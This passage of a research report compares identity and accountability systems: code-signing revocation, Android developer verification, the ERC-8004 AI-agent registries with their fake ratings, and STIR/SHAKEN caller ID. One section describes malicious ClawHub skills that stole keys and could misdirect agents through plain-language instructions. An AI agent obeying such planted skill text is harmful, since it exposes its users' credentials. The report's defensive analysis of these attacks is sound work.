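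Kotzias and colleagues proposed *hard revocation*, which would invalidate everything a publisher had ever signed with the certificate. This works well if a criminal obtained the certificate, but it harms an honest company whose key was stolen, because it also disables the company's own products. Zhao and colleagues found that 78 percent of the stolen certificates in their data were still used to sign harmless software after the theft. Many of the owners presumably did not know that someone else was using their key.

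Most certificates that criminals abuse never reach this stage:

| Study | Abused certificates | Share revoked |
|---|---|---|
| Kotzias and colleagues, 2015 | More than 2,170, for malware and unwanted programs | 17% for malware, 15% for unwanted programs |
| Kim and colleagues, 2017 | 111, for malware | 24% |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2026 | 11,797, for malware | 18% |

The samples differ too much to show a trend, and Zhao's includes many old certificates. Authorities revoked newer ones more often, especially those issued after 2019. Even so, about 91,000 of the 228,000 malware files with certificates from real authorities passed Microsoft's checking tool, including its test for revocation. One unrevoked certificate from 2013 had signed 2,089 malware files. Authorities can no longer publish revocations for some older certificates because the certificates they used to sign revocation notices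 are no longer valid.

Rules against abuse did little where no one had set up a way to receive complaints. Of the 17 certificate authorities that Kotzias and colleagues reviewed in 2015, only six had policies that specifically allowed them to revoke a certificate for signing malicious code, and only four gave a contact for reporting abuse.

Offenders also returned under nearly the same name. Zhao and colleagues grouped the abused certificates by their holders' names and keys and found 27 percent of the groups contained several certificates. Some of the names differed by a single character, such as "AppIe" with a capital i for the l. In 315 cases, the holder avoided the effect of a revocation on their malware by having another certificate ready. An authority could have caught many of these applicants by comparing each new name with the names on certificates it had already revoked.

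Revocation can still interrupt an attack when someone acts quickly and on a large scale. In October 2025 Microsoft said it had disrupted a ransomware campaign by revoking more than 200 certificates, which the attackers had used to sign fake Teams installers. One group had collected that many identities before Microsoft intervened.

AI agents avoid part of the problem with timestamps. A firm can check an agent's status before each payment, so a revocation can take effect at the next one, whereas a malicious program may have done its harm before revocation. This helps only if someone revokes the agent's identity, and the authorities in these studies mostly failed to revoke even though they had the power and a duty to do so.

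### Signatures as evidence

Signatures were very useful to researchers, which supports the case for identity layers. Kotzias and colleagues used details in the signatures to group programs by the operation behind them, and so found OutBrowse's 40 companies. They also produced a list of malicious certificates nine times as long as existing lists. Zhao and colleagues reported their findings to the 20 most affected certificate authorities, and three of these, Sectigo, GlobalSign and Entrust, confirmed the reports and revoked certificates.

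Researchers have identified certificates before anyone used them for an attack. *P wave of malicious code signing*, a 2024 conference paper, describes how certificate sellers signed harmless programs and uploaded them to public malware-scanning services to see whether antivirus products would accept the certificates. The researchers collected the uploads, noted the certificates, and correctly predicted some of the later abuse.

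A false name on a certificate, like a false address in a domain record, can connect one offense to another. Defenders can then block a whole family of programs, which reduces the losses from each. But the name may not lead to someone who can be sued or arrested, since the record may not include the seller's customer.

Nobody has established whether this benefit outweighs the protection that signatures give to malware. Zhao and colleagues found that an average of 51 days passed between the signing of a malware file and its first detection on VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus products. The average was 66 days for malware signed with stolen keys and 25 days for malware signed under the stolen identity of a real company. They infer that stolen keys make malware harder to find. But they give no figure for unsigned malware, so we can't tell how much of the delay the signature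 caused.

### Apple's automated scan

Apple asks more of developers who distribute Mac programs outside its App Store. They must join its developer program, sign their programs with a certificate from Apple, and upload each one for *notarization*. Apple's servers scan the program for malicious content and signing errors, usually within minutes. If the program passes, they issue an electronic ticket that the Mac checks for when the user first opens it. No person reviews the program, and Apple leaves its design and purpose largely to the developer.

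Unlike a Windows certificate authority, Apple therefore sees each program before it reaches users. It can also withdraw approval from one program or from everything a developer has signed. But the scan has missed some ordinary malware. In August 2020 a researcher noticed that Apple had notarized Shlayer, a common program that installs unwanted advertising software. Apple revoked the developer's certificate, but within two days the same campaign was distributing new notarized copies under another developer's identity.

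In December 2025, researchers found another notarized Mac program, which downloaded password-stealing software. Apple revoked the certificate after they reported it. Apple's scan had covered only the program the developer uploaded, and the harmful part arrived later from a server.

These cases show that malware can pass the scan, but they don't show how much it has blocked. They suggest that scanning works better alongside revocation than in place of it.

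### Android developer verification

Google is now introducing an identity requirement that closely resembles a neutral identity layer. Android users have always been able to *sideload* apps, which means installing them from outside an official store, such as from a website. In August 2025, Google vice president Frey announced in *A new layer of security for certified Android devices* (2025) that developers of such apps would have to prove their identity to Google and register their apps. Frey compared this to an airport ID check, which is separate from bag screening. Google would confirm who the developer was without reviewing the app's contents.

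Developer registration is meant to stop repeat offenders. When Google takes down a fake banking app today, the developer can soon release another one anonymously. If developers have to register, the offender needs a new identity each time. Google's malware scanner, Play Protect, still operates separately and may scan sideloaded apps, as SC Media notes, so registration doesn't replace the existing check on content.

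#### Google's evidence

Frey wrote that Google had found over 50 times more malware from sideloaded sources on the internet than in apps on Google Play, its official store. In March 2026, Android Developers' *Android developer verification* raised the figure to 90 times. This difference is weak evidence about the effect of identity checks, because Google Play verifies developers and also reviews their apps, scans them and removes those that break its rules. Any of these measures could account for most of the difference, and the new program extends only developer verification to sideloaded apps.

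Frey's other evidence is more relevant. Malwarebytes' *Developer verification* describes how Google began requiring more identification from Play developers in 2023, including a business identification number. Frey wrote that Google had seen firsthand how helpful this was against malware and fraud, but gave no numbers. In its yearly reviews, Google said it banned 173,000 developer accounts from Play in 2022, 333,000 in 2023 and 158,000 in 2024. The fall in 2024 could mean that fewer offenders got in, that Google had caught an unusually large number the year before, or that it was missing more of them. Over the same three years, the number of rule-breaking apps that Google blocked rose from 1.43 million to 2.36 million.

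#### The rollout so far

Google originally planned to require a verified developer for any app installed on a certified device in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore or Thailand from September 2026. In June, Android Developers announced a narrower start. The requirement took effect in those countries on 30 September, but only for apps from seven participating stores, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store. Google will extend it to other countries from January 2027 and then, over several months, to every source of apps.

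*Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Google's statement that the apps registered so far account for more than 99 percent of Android installs worldwide. This shows that most popular apps already had developers willing to identify themselves. The results published so far cover registrations, not fraud, so they don't show whether fewer people have installed malware. The first phase couldn't provide much evidence anyway, because it leaves out the sideloaded apps that Google considers the main danger.

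Google has also made it harder to install unregistered apps. According to Simons (2026), in *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*, a user has to turn on a hidden setting, confirm that nobody is pressuring them, restart the phone, wait 24 hours, and then return to the setting. Many scams depend on a caller who hurries the victim into installing an app, so a day's delay could prevent thefts whether or not anybody knows who made the app. If fraud falls in 2027, it will be difficult to say how much of the drop came from identifying developers and how much from the delay.

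Judging by the history of Windows signing, Google's identity checks will probably stop some malware authors, have no effect on companies with unpleasant but lawful apps, and create a market for verified accounts. Google has an advantage over the certificate authorities because it runs the only register and can notice when a banned developer returns under a similar name. The program's success will depend largely on whether Google looks for such developers.

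#### Objections

F-Droid, a nonprofit store for open-source apps, has been one of the program's main opponents. It checks apps rather than their developers. Its servers build each app from public source code, and the builds are reproducible, so outsiders can confirm that the app matches the code, as Neowin's *Google's shocking developer decree struggles to justify the urgent threat to F-Droid* explains. A malicious developer can still hide something harmful in public code, but can't easily add code that outsiders have no chance to inspect. F-Droid's volunteers therefore consider a developer's passport irrelevant to whether an app is safe.

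F-Droid also says that it can't force developers to register with Google, and that registering their apps itself would amount to taking over exclusive distribution rights. Its board member Marc Prud'hommeaux called the registration requirement a "choke point" (Ticong, 2025, *Open-Source Android Apps at Risk Under Google’s New Decree*). Google has since published instructions for registering apps from open-source stores, but developers who won't identify themselves to Google will still be left out.

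The digital rights group EFF asks why Google needs a driver's license to evaluate whether an app is safe. Google would answer that it isn't evaluating safety at this stage, only making it harder for offenders to come back. EFF's stronger objection is that Google is building a database of nearly every Android developer. A developer of a tool for dissidents may have good reason to fear that a government will demand the records.

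Almost 40 organizations signed an open letter against the program, according to Techlore's *Google Is Closing Android. 37 Orgs Are Fighting Back*. The Keep Android Open campaign exaggerates when it claims that Google will irrevocably block people from running the software they choose, since they can still do so after the 24-hour wait. But a small developer might well lose most of its users if each had to go through those steps. *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that in a poll of readers by the website Android Authority, 82 percent called the approach overkill or said that it made Android less open. The site's readers are mostly enthusiasts, so the poll is weak evidence of what other Android users think.

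Google makes an exception for students and hobbyists, who can share apps with up to 50 devices without paying a fee or showing government identification. The limit keeps the loss from any one anonymous account small, but someone who could open hundreds of accounts would get around it. An identity layer for agents could similarly let unidentified owners run agents with low spending limits.

### What store review adds and what it costs

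A reviewed app store checks the developer's identity, examines the app before publication, and keeps applying its rules afterwards. Google's comparison of Play with sideloaded sources is some evidence that this combination works, though Google did the measuring and has an interest in the result. Users also help one another somewhat through ratings and complaints that the store can act on. Collins (2026), in *Watch out, Google Play's Early Access could become a breeding ground*, worries about malicious apps in Play's Early Access program because apps there have no public ratings or reviews.

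App store review misses some harmful apps. Bitdefender, a security company, observes that criminals keep finding new ways past the protections on Google Play. F-Droid calls the commercial stores hotbeds of spyware and scams, though it competes with them for users. People have reason to trust an app from an official store more than one from an unknown website, so each mistake by the reviewers may affect more people.

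Review also gives the store power over lawful apps. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of US immigration agents, after the Justice Department asked it to. Apple cited information from law enforcement about risks to officers' safety, while the developer accused the company of giving in to the government. Most American iPhone owners had no practical way to install the app from anywhere else, so Apple, rightly or wrongly, made the decision for them. Android users could have sideloaded a similar app, a freedom that F-Droid and its allies fear losing.

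For AI agents, the review before publication would probably be less valuable than the rules that apply afterwards. A reviewer can examine an app as a fixed file, at least until it downloads something new. An agent's owner can change its instructions or model at any time, often without sending the customer anything a reviewer could inspect. A store would have found nothing wrong during the payment agent's three honest weeks, but it could have removed the agent as soon as the first customer complained. DNSid leaves that decision to the owner.

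## Observation of open registries of AI agents

ERC-8004 is a public standard for listing AI agents on blockchains, which are shared records kept by many computers so that no single operator can rewrite past entries. Nobody runs it the way Apple or Google runs an app store. It records agents' identities and ratings of their work. Its first months therefore show how well outsiders judge agents' conduct when an identity system relies on them to do so.

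### How an agent registers

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three registries, for identity, reputation and validation. The first two went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026, and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later.

To register an agent, its owner sends a request from a *wallet*, a key pair whose public half works like an account number. The identity registry issues a numbered digital token for the agent. The token can point to an optional registration file that describes the agent and lists the addresses where other software can reach it. Registration does not require the owner's name. If the thief had registered the payment agent this way, the defrauded firm could have traced it to a wallet, which anyone can create for free.

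Any wallet can rate any agent, except the registered wallets of the agent's owner and authorized operators. A rating is a number with up to two tags indicating what it measures. The reviewer can attach a link to further details, such as proof of payment. An earlier draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* limited scores to between 0 and 100 and required the agent's side to authorize each reviewer, but stated that Sybil attacks would still be possible. The version in use has neither restriction.

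The validation registry is meant to record independent checks of an agent's work. For example, a validator could repeat a task and forfeit a deposit for reporting the result dishonestly. This registry is the part of ERC-8004 closest to a test of conduct, but it was not running during the first months. *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026) reported in September that the developers had pulled the registry back for rework.

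### What people registered

Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and rating on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 for *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), the first study to cover several blockchains. Another study, *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026), covers only the first 10,000 agents on one blockchain.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
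|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with no link to a registration file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Agents with a valid file and at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as probable Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

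Xiong and colleagues counted services that owners had declared, whether or not they worked, although the study's summary calls them "live". The share of working agents may be lower still. ASPERN's *Where anyone was rated*, a page of live statistics from an analytics website, reports that only 369 of 2,520 agent hosts responded successfully when ASPERN contacted them on 2 December.

Many registrations were copies. A single description, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation", appears in the registrations of 49,187 agents, almost all on BNB Smart Chain. On Ethereum, nearly half of all agents came from transactions that registered several agents at once.

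Some of this is innocent. A platform called Nookplot appears to have registered 6,975 identities on Base and transferred nearly all of them to separate wallets. Other owners may have reserved an identity for later. But the 170,000 registrations are a poor measure of how many agents are operating, and a relying party can't tell a working agent from a placeholder without opening the file and trying the service.

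### How cheaply ratings move

The reputation registry can return a plain average of an agent's ratings. This average often means little, because some reviewers enter a score out of 100, others a score out of 5, and others the agent's revenue in dollars. The registry also accepts such extreme numbers that one rating can move any average anywhere. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single reviewer could have brought that average down to zero.

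Capping ratings at 100 would prevent this but would still leave most scores easy to raise. The number of perfect ratings needed is

*k* = *n* × (*τ* − *m*) / (100 − *τ*), rounded up

where *n* is the number of existing ratings, *m* is their average and *τ* is the target. An agent with four ratings averaging 85 needs two more ratings of 100 to reach 90. Xiong and colleagues calculated that the median agent on each blockchain needed just one.

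The median fee for submitting a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base. For a typical agent, this fee is the whole cost of fabricating a good reputation or, without a cap, of destroying one. Among agents on Base to which the researchers could attribute payments, the median had received only 70 cents, but that was still 259 times the fee for a rating.

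A careful relying party would filter the ratings rather than use the plain average. According to the standard, unfiltered ratings are open to Sybil attacks, and its summary function requires the user to choose whose ratings to include. The manufacturing firm could count only ratings from companies it knows, but an unknown payment agent might have none from them. Xiong and colleagues found that the services expected to vet reviewers did not yet exist. At least 98.7 percent of the ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a completed task.

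### Tracing the reviewers

A new wallet usually needs money for fees, and the blockchain shows where its first payment came from. Xiong and colleagues traced these payments back from each reviewer and flagged reviewers who shared a source. On BNB Smart Chain, one source had funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of all ratings there. Almost three quarters of these reviewers' ratings gave the same score, 70. They are very unlikely to be 20 independent customers.

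The method is less convincing as a way to estimate the overall share of fake reviewers. Unrelated people can share a first funder, for instance when one platform sets up wallets for all its users, and the researchers don't estimate how often the method flags honest reviewers. This is a real concern on Base, where the method flagged 92.6 percent of the 770 ratings that cited proof of payment, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. The researchers conclude that these proofs are meaningless because reviewers can enter anything they like. Yet 669 of the ratings cite a code that matches an actual payment on the blockchain. The reviewers may have copied other people's codes or paid real money as part of a scheme, but some may have been genuine customers.

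The method also misses some groups because it excludes wallets first funded through a *smart contract*, a program that runs on the blockchain. Xiong and colleagues looked at these wallets separately and found that one operator on Base had funded 80 of them. Each gave ten ratings of 100, and 79 were never active again.

Coordinated reviewers weren't always trying to raise scores. When the researchers removed the flagged ratings, the median score of agents that still had other ratings fell by 11 points on Ethereum, as one would expect if the flagged reviewers had been inflating it. But the median change on BNB Smart Chain was a rise of 9.1 points, and scores on Base hardly moved. Many of the flagged ratings there may come from software that scores every agent it finds, which would make them poor evidence of quality but not fraudulent.

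Ethereum has the best evidence of deliberately inflated ratings. Among agents with ratings, flagged reviewers had rated 81 percent of those with a valid file and a service, but only 9 percent of those with no file, so they concentrated on agents that a customer might hire. The study did not examine whether any customer lost money as a result.

### Proposed repairs and later growth

Xiong and colleagues recommend a standard test for whether an agent is live, so directories can hide placeholders. For ratings, they want fixed units, a median or trimmed average, and a limit on each reviewer's influence. They would also require evidence of a real transaction, make influence more expensive when more money is at stake, and group reviewers by funding source or verified identity.

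Requiring a payment would help less than it seems to, because owners can pay their own agents from another wallet and lose only the fees. A deposit that owners forfeit for bad work would cost them more. In the developers' forum thread *ERC-8004*, the maker of a system called AgentBond proposes such a deposit, with disputes settled by a two-out-of-three vote.

In another design, Cairn, agents are asked to submit evidence with their ratings, and older ratings count for less. Chard (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, tested it against simulated liars and colluding reviewers. Simulations are a sensible start, but real attackers can adapt to its rules.

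The Ethereum developers' comments on the findings led to revisions in the study. ERC-8004 was still a draft in September. *ERC-8126*, a separate Ethereum draft, would add security checks and a risk score from 0 to 100. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes that penalties follow an agent from one blockchain to another, even if its owner disconnects the penalized identity. An owner could still avoid the penalties by starting again with an unconnected wallet.

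The registry has grown. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 386,665 identities and 527,270 ratings on 26 blockchains on 3 August. Its data come from a different index, which showed fewer ratings on BNB Smart Chain in August than Xiong and colleagues had found in May, so the two studies can't be used together to calculate a growth rate. In early December, ASPERN counted 2.36 million registrations. Ten addresses had written 34 percent of the ratings ASPERN had read, and 92 percent of rated agents had only one reviewer.

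### A marketplace for agent skills

Agents also rely on strangers for *skills*, packages of instructions and files that tell an agent how to do a particular task. ClawHub is the main marketplace for skills used by an agent called OpenClaw. To publish there in early 2026, a person needed only a skill file and an account more than a week old on the code-hosting site GitHub.

Koi Security audited ClawHub in late January and found that 341 of its 2,857 skills, about 12 percent, were malicious, according to *ASTELD* (2026). A later scan by Bitdefender found at least 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by 5 February investigators had connected at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. Many of the skills stole passwords and keys. The attackers had inflated download counts and ratings, so the marketplace's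 reputation signals steered people toward the malicious skills.

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* argues that nobody could have distinguished the twelve accounts from honest newcomers in advance, because no skill marketplace ties publications to a verified identity. That is probably true of their names, but their behavior was unusual. A limit on how many skills a new account could publish would have forced the attackers to open many more accounts, without requiring anyone to prove their identity. After the discovery, investigators could use the accounts to find related skills, much as researchers use false names in domain records.

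OpenClaw responded by adopting VirusTotal's scanning, which checks the skill instead of the publisher. *SoK* (2026) reports that VirusTotal's analysis of more than 3,000 skills found hundreds with malicious characteristics. But *ASTELD* considers such scanning fundamentally insufficient, because a skill can misdirect an agent in ordinary language, without malicious code. AI models that read the text might do better, as the best of them did with deceptive Agent Cards.

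Scanners also differ in what they flag as malicious. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes an analysis in which three scanning tools checked 67,453 submissions. Of the skills that at least one tool flagged as malicious, more than 80 percent were flagged by only one tool and 0.69 percent by all three. Either most of the flags were false alarms or each tool missed most of what the others caught. Either way, a marketplace that relies on one scanner has a serious problem.

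### Would legal owners help?

ERC-8004 and ClawHub gave accounts to owners who had paid almost nothing and had not proved their names, so neither offered victims much accountability. Ratings didn't solve this because the reviewers' identities cost just as little. In Friedman and Resnick's model of cheap pseudonyms, the history attached to a name is at least true. On ERC-8004, an owner can fabricate that history or buy it, because the token for an established agent can be sold and, as Singh points out, the agent's reputation goes with it.

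Tying agents and reviewers to legal entities would make both kinds of identity more expensive. Ian Carroll paid $100 to register a second company named Stripe. At that price, ten fake corporate reviewers would cost $1,000, compared with about 3 cents in rating fees on Base. The registry could also count one vote per company and refuse an owner it had already expelled, and a defrauded customer would have a company to sue. An owner with 40 companies, like the software distributor OutBrowse, could still get around these rules, but would have to pay to register each company.

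Registering a company would be far too expensive for much of today's trade between agents. Jin and colleagues found 11.64 million payments on Base in 30 days through x402, a system that lets software pay for services automatically. The average payment was 5.5 cents. Few people would register a company for an agent that earns 70 cents, so a registry that required it would lose honest owners as well as fake ones.

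The honest owner of a payment agent with access to a manufacturer's accounts can easily afford a $100 registration, but so can a thief. The benefit of registration therefore depends mostly on whether a court can reach the people and money behind the company that registered the agent.

One proposal in the *ERC-8004* thread would leave the open registry as it is and add stricter checks for agents that handle regulated assets. A verified person or company would give each of these agents a mandate with a time limit and a spending cap, and software would check the mandate before each transfer. Small agents that don't handle regulated assets could stay anonymous.

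The ERC-8004 studies can't show how well verifying agents' legal owners would work, because the registry doesn't verify them. A fair test would compare complaints or losses among agents with and without verified owners on the same registry, doing similar work. The Agent Name Service could eventually allow this comparison because its Legal Entity Identifier is optional, but someone would have to record the complaints. Owners who chose to be verified might also have already been more honest, so researchers would learn more from a registry that required verification for some kinds of agents before others.

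## Identity systems with conduct rules attached: caller ID and proposals for agents

The US telephone network began by identifying the phone company behind each call and added conduct rules later. The rules came in stages, so we can see roughly what changed after each one, although other things were changing at the same time.

Callers used to be able to display almost any number on the recipient's phone, a trick called *spoofing*. Fraudsters used it to pose as banks, often in *robocalls*, which are dialed by machine and usually play a recording. Some robocalls are lawful, such as a pharmacy's reminders. In 2019 Congress directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, to require a call-signing system called STIR/SHAKEN by June 2021.

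### How phone companies sign calls

When someone makes a call, their phone company creates a short digital record with the caller's number, the company's name and a grade of A, B or C. It signs the record and sends it with the call. The recipient's phone company checks the signature and can use the result to decide whether to block the call or label it as suspicious.

The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposals from May, explains the three grades, which engineers call attestation levels:

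| Level | What the phone company asserts |
|---|---|
| A | It put the call on the network, knows the customer, and has verified that the customer may use the number |
| B | It put the call on the network and knows the customer, but has not verified the number |
| C | It can't meet the requirements for A or B, for instance because the call came from abroad |

"Attestation" means something weaker here than it did for AI agents' labels. The signature proves which phone company made the assertion, but not that the assertion is true. *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (2023) points out that the system authenticates only the company, and that the grade rests solely on the company's word. Even an accurate A grade shows only that the caller may use the number. A swindler who calls from a properly rented number correctly receives an A, just as the payment agent correctly passed its identity check.

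To sign calls, a phone company needs a token from the Governance Authority, which the industry runs and pays for. An applicant must have a revenue form on file, a company code and a registration with the FCC. According to the FCC, the Governance Authority doesn't evaluate whether the applicant is a legitimate business. It does require accurate grades, so STIR/SHAKEN was nearly, but never entirely, neutral.

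### What signatures changed

TransNexus, which sells robocall prevention software, publishes monthly figures from hundreds of phone companies. These come from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026*:

| Calls | Share of calls received | Robocalls among them |
|---|---|---|
| Signed, level A | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| Signed, level B | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| Signed, level C | 8.0% | 7.8% |
| All calls | 100% | 3.2% |

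If the overall robocall rate includes unsigned calls, these figures imply that at least 43 percent of robocalls arrived signed. The share may be higher, because TransNexus puts signed calls at 54.8 percent of the total, which is more than the sum of the three levels. Signatures were even more common among suspected illegal calls. The originating phone company had signed 65 percent of those that investigators traced in 2025, according to TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025*.

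The grades carry some information, since calls with an A were half as likely to be robocalls as calls in general. But they are much less useful against the signers with the highest share of robocalls. The top ten gave an A to 71 percent of the calls they signed. The FCC worries that wrong grades "may lend false legitimacy to bad actors". Call-screening software uses the grades, so a false A can help a scam call get through even if the person who answers has never heard of STIR/SHAKEN.

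It is unclear how much spoofing the signatures prevented. Only about 75 of the traced cases in 2025 involved a spoofed number with an A. But the American Bankers Association found that more than half of 12,900 calls spoofing the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare companies had an A or a B. The two samples are too different to show a trend. In the best-known case, Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 spoofed robocalls that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice.

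It is also hard to credit signatures with any fall in robocalls. *Robocalls* (2026) describes a 2020 study that recorded unsolicited calls to as many as 66,606 phone lines over 11 months. The study found that robocalls were already declining a year before the deadline and that robocallers had adapted to the new system.

Signatures did help identify the phone companies responsible. ZipDX, which analyzes robocalls, found that 25 carriers accounted for 80 percent of the illegal calls in its data. The Governance Authority's annual report, STI-GA (2026), states that signatures make it faster to trace a call to its source. But other phone companies earn money from the calls they pass on, and some kept accepting traffic from known offenders. According to a consumer group that the FCC quotes, investigators repeatedly notified companies that SK Teleco was a source of scam calls, but its calls continued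 to get through. The FCC didn't cut SK Teleco off until June 2026.

### Half the calls are still unsigned

STIR/SHAKEN works only on networks that use internet technology, so a call can lose its signature if it crosses older equipment. TNS, another call-screening company, reports that 85 percent of calls between the largest carriers were signed in 2025, and that the share was lower among smaller carriers.

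Phone companies could also sign their calls with another company's certificate, which hid who was responsible for the grade. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025) ended this practice on 18 September 2025. More than 550 companies joined the signing system that year, most of them between June and September. That September, 38.0 percent of calls arrived signed, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025*, and the share rose by almost 17 percentage points over the next 11 months.

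The rule probably explains most of the new members, but it doesn't necessarily explain the rise in signed calls. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from June 2025* shows that the share of calls that were signed had already reached 49.3 percent in October 2024 before falling, so much of the increase was a recovery. Upgrades to old networks may also have contributed.

### Mitigation plans and removals

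In 2021 the FCC opened the Robocall Mitigation Database, where phone companies certify whether they sign calls using STIR/SHAKEN. At first, only companies given extra time to adopt STIR/SHAKEN had to file a plan for reducing illegal robocalls. The FCC later extended this requirement to every company that carries calls. Phone companies may accept calls directly only from companies in the database, so removal effectively disconnects a company from the US network.

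The plans made a conduct rule a condition of admission, but for years hardly anyone enforced it. In October 2022 the FCC was about to remove seven companies that had filed no actual plan, a step the privacy group EPIC considered far short of what was needed (EPIC's *FCC Prohibits Call Traffic from Providers That Failed to File* (2022)). Some companies had uploaded irrelevant documents, such as a screenshot of the FCC's own website.

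The FCC removed 185 companies from its Robocall Mitigation Database in early August 2025 and more than 1,200 on 25 August, for failing to keep accurate certifications (FCC, 2025). By July 2026, it had removed more than 1,400 since January 2025, according to *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (FCC, 2026).

Robocalls fell during the same period, but the decline began well before the August removals. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 3.8 Billion Robocalls in October 2025* (2025) reports a drop of nearly 24 percent from a year earlier. The number had been falling every month since April, though the total for the first ten months of 2025 was slightly higher than a year before. The removed companies may also have carried few calls. When the FCC began proceedings against more than 2,000 companies in December 2024, the Governance Authority found only 52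 that might also have had a signing token.

Most removals were for faulty paperwork, which is easier to prove than complicity in fraud. The Danish domain registry likewise suspended more names for false contact details than for crime. On 2 September 2026 the FCC removed 14 more companies for deficient filings, after ordering them to correct the problems or explain themselves (Sandberg (2026), in *FCC Crackdown on Illegal Robocallers!*). In November the FCC came closer to judging conduct. It cut off eight companies that had ignored requests to help trace illegal calls, despite a requirement to answer within 24 hours, according to Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026).

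Identity can also be a reason for exclusion in itself. On 19 November the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecom companies from getting US phone numbers directly, citing scam calls and espionage (Phillips (2026), in *Fed up with robocalls?*).

A removed company needs the FCC's permission to file again, but its owners may be able to return under a different name. The FCC is investigating whether offenders prepare for this by keeping *dummy filings*, which are entries for companies that don't really operate. Investigators tracing calls in 2025 came across an average of at least 30 new phone companies a month, and some filings used stolen identities.

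To make returning more expensive, the FCC has asked whether companies should have to provide a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay if the company doesn't. The bank would examine the company first, and the FCC could collect fines that a shell company would otherwise never pay. The FCC suggested exempting companies with three years in business, so the requirement would spare most established companies but make it harder for honest new ones to start.

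### An authority that mostly revoked for unpaid fees

The Governance Authority can revoke the token of a phone company that breaks its rules, including the rule on accurate grades. Its report for 2025 lists these revocations:

| Reason | Companies | Later reinstated |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid fees | 99 | 40 |
| Missing revenue data, which determines the fee | 99 | 20 |
| Removal from the FCC's database | 7 | Not reported |

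The Governance Authority told the FCC that it had never permanently revoked a token on its own initiative except over fees and revenue data. It had contacted some companies about wrong grades, but they fixed the problem before losing their tokens or soon enough to get them back. The FCC thinks the complaint process is too formal and the enforcement may be too forgiving. A company can appeal a revocation to the FCC, but none has.

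Adding a misconduct clause to a neutral identity layer may not be enough to fix it. The Governance Authority had such a clause, the power to revoke and a complaint form, but its board represents the industry it supervises.

The FCC has proposed that the Governance Authority check who owns each applicant, exchange information with investigators, act without waiting for a formal complaint, and report on its enforcement every quarter. The FCC also asked whether 10 business days is enough time to review evidence and whether the authority needs legal protection when it revokes a token.

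### Rules that could apply to agents

#### A duty to respond

Agent platforms could have a duty similar to the one for tracing calls. If Brightledger were a platform, it would have 24 hours after a credible complaint to tell an investigator which customer ran the payment agent. A regulator would only have to check the dated requests and replies to see whether Brightledger answered. ICANN's contracts go further and require registrars to act on certain kinds of abuse. Neither DNSid nor the Agent Name Service imposes either duty on agents' owners.

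Before any penalty, a platform should get a warning and a chance to respond, as phone companies usually do. A large platform could easily meet the duty, but someone who runs one agent alone would find it hard to meet while on holiday. Users could stay anonymous to the public, though not to their platform.

#### Revocation for misconduct

An outside authority could withdraw an agent's identity after reviewing evidence such as signed instructions, bank records and complaints. Under DNSid, only the owner can withdraw it. The FCC's proposals for phone companies are a reasonable model: a deadline for reviewing evidence, immediate suspension in the worst cases, and an appeal to a public body. They also raise the question of whether victims should be able to appeal a decision not to act.

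Mistakes would harm small developers. If a phone company loses its token for paying a fee late, getting it back can take up to five business days after it pays, and a business that depends on one agent might lose its customers in that time. Relying on a central authority has other risks. During the US government shutdown in 2025, new phone companies could not join the signing system because the officials who approve them couldn't check the FCC's databases.

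#### Assurance tiers

Several designs assign agents levels that mostly measure the quality of the identity system. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) describes three levels. The lowest accepts existing login systems, the middle one adds verifiable permissions and revocation, and the highest adds permanent audit records. Such levels could encourage owners to meet higher standards, but a thief with good engineers could also aim for the highest one.

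*Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026) proposes five trust levels, from unsigned to fully audited, that describe how much assurance an issuer can give about an agent's identity. Sharif treats trust as a separate judgment, which each relying party makes based on its own policy, the agent's history and other parties' statements. The distinction is sensible, but a buyer who sees "trust level 4" could easily miss it.

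In Sharif's design, the issuer assigns an agent's level based on evidence about keys and records. An appeal would therefore concern whether the agent meets technical requirements, not how it treated anyone. The work of reaching a high level burdens small developers most. Anonymous users could be stuck at the lowest level if relying parties start to demand high levels for ordinary tasks.

#### Independent certification

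An independent certifier can test what an agent does. In 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched the AIUC-1 standard, which combines outside audits with repeated technical tests, such as whether an agent leaks data or takes actions it shouldn't. The company links certification to insurance, so lenient testing could cost an insurer money. TRUSTe had the opposite incentive because it earned fees from the websites it certified and lost nothing directly if they misbehaved.

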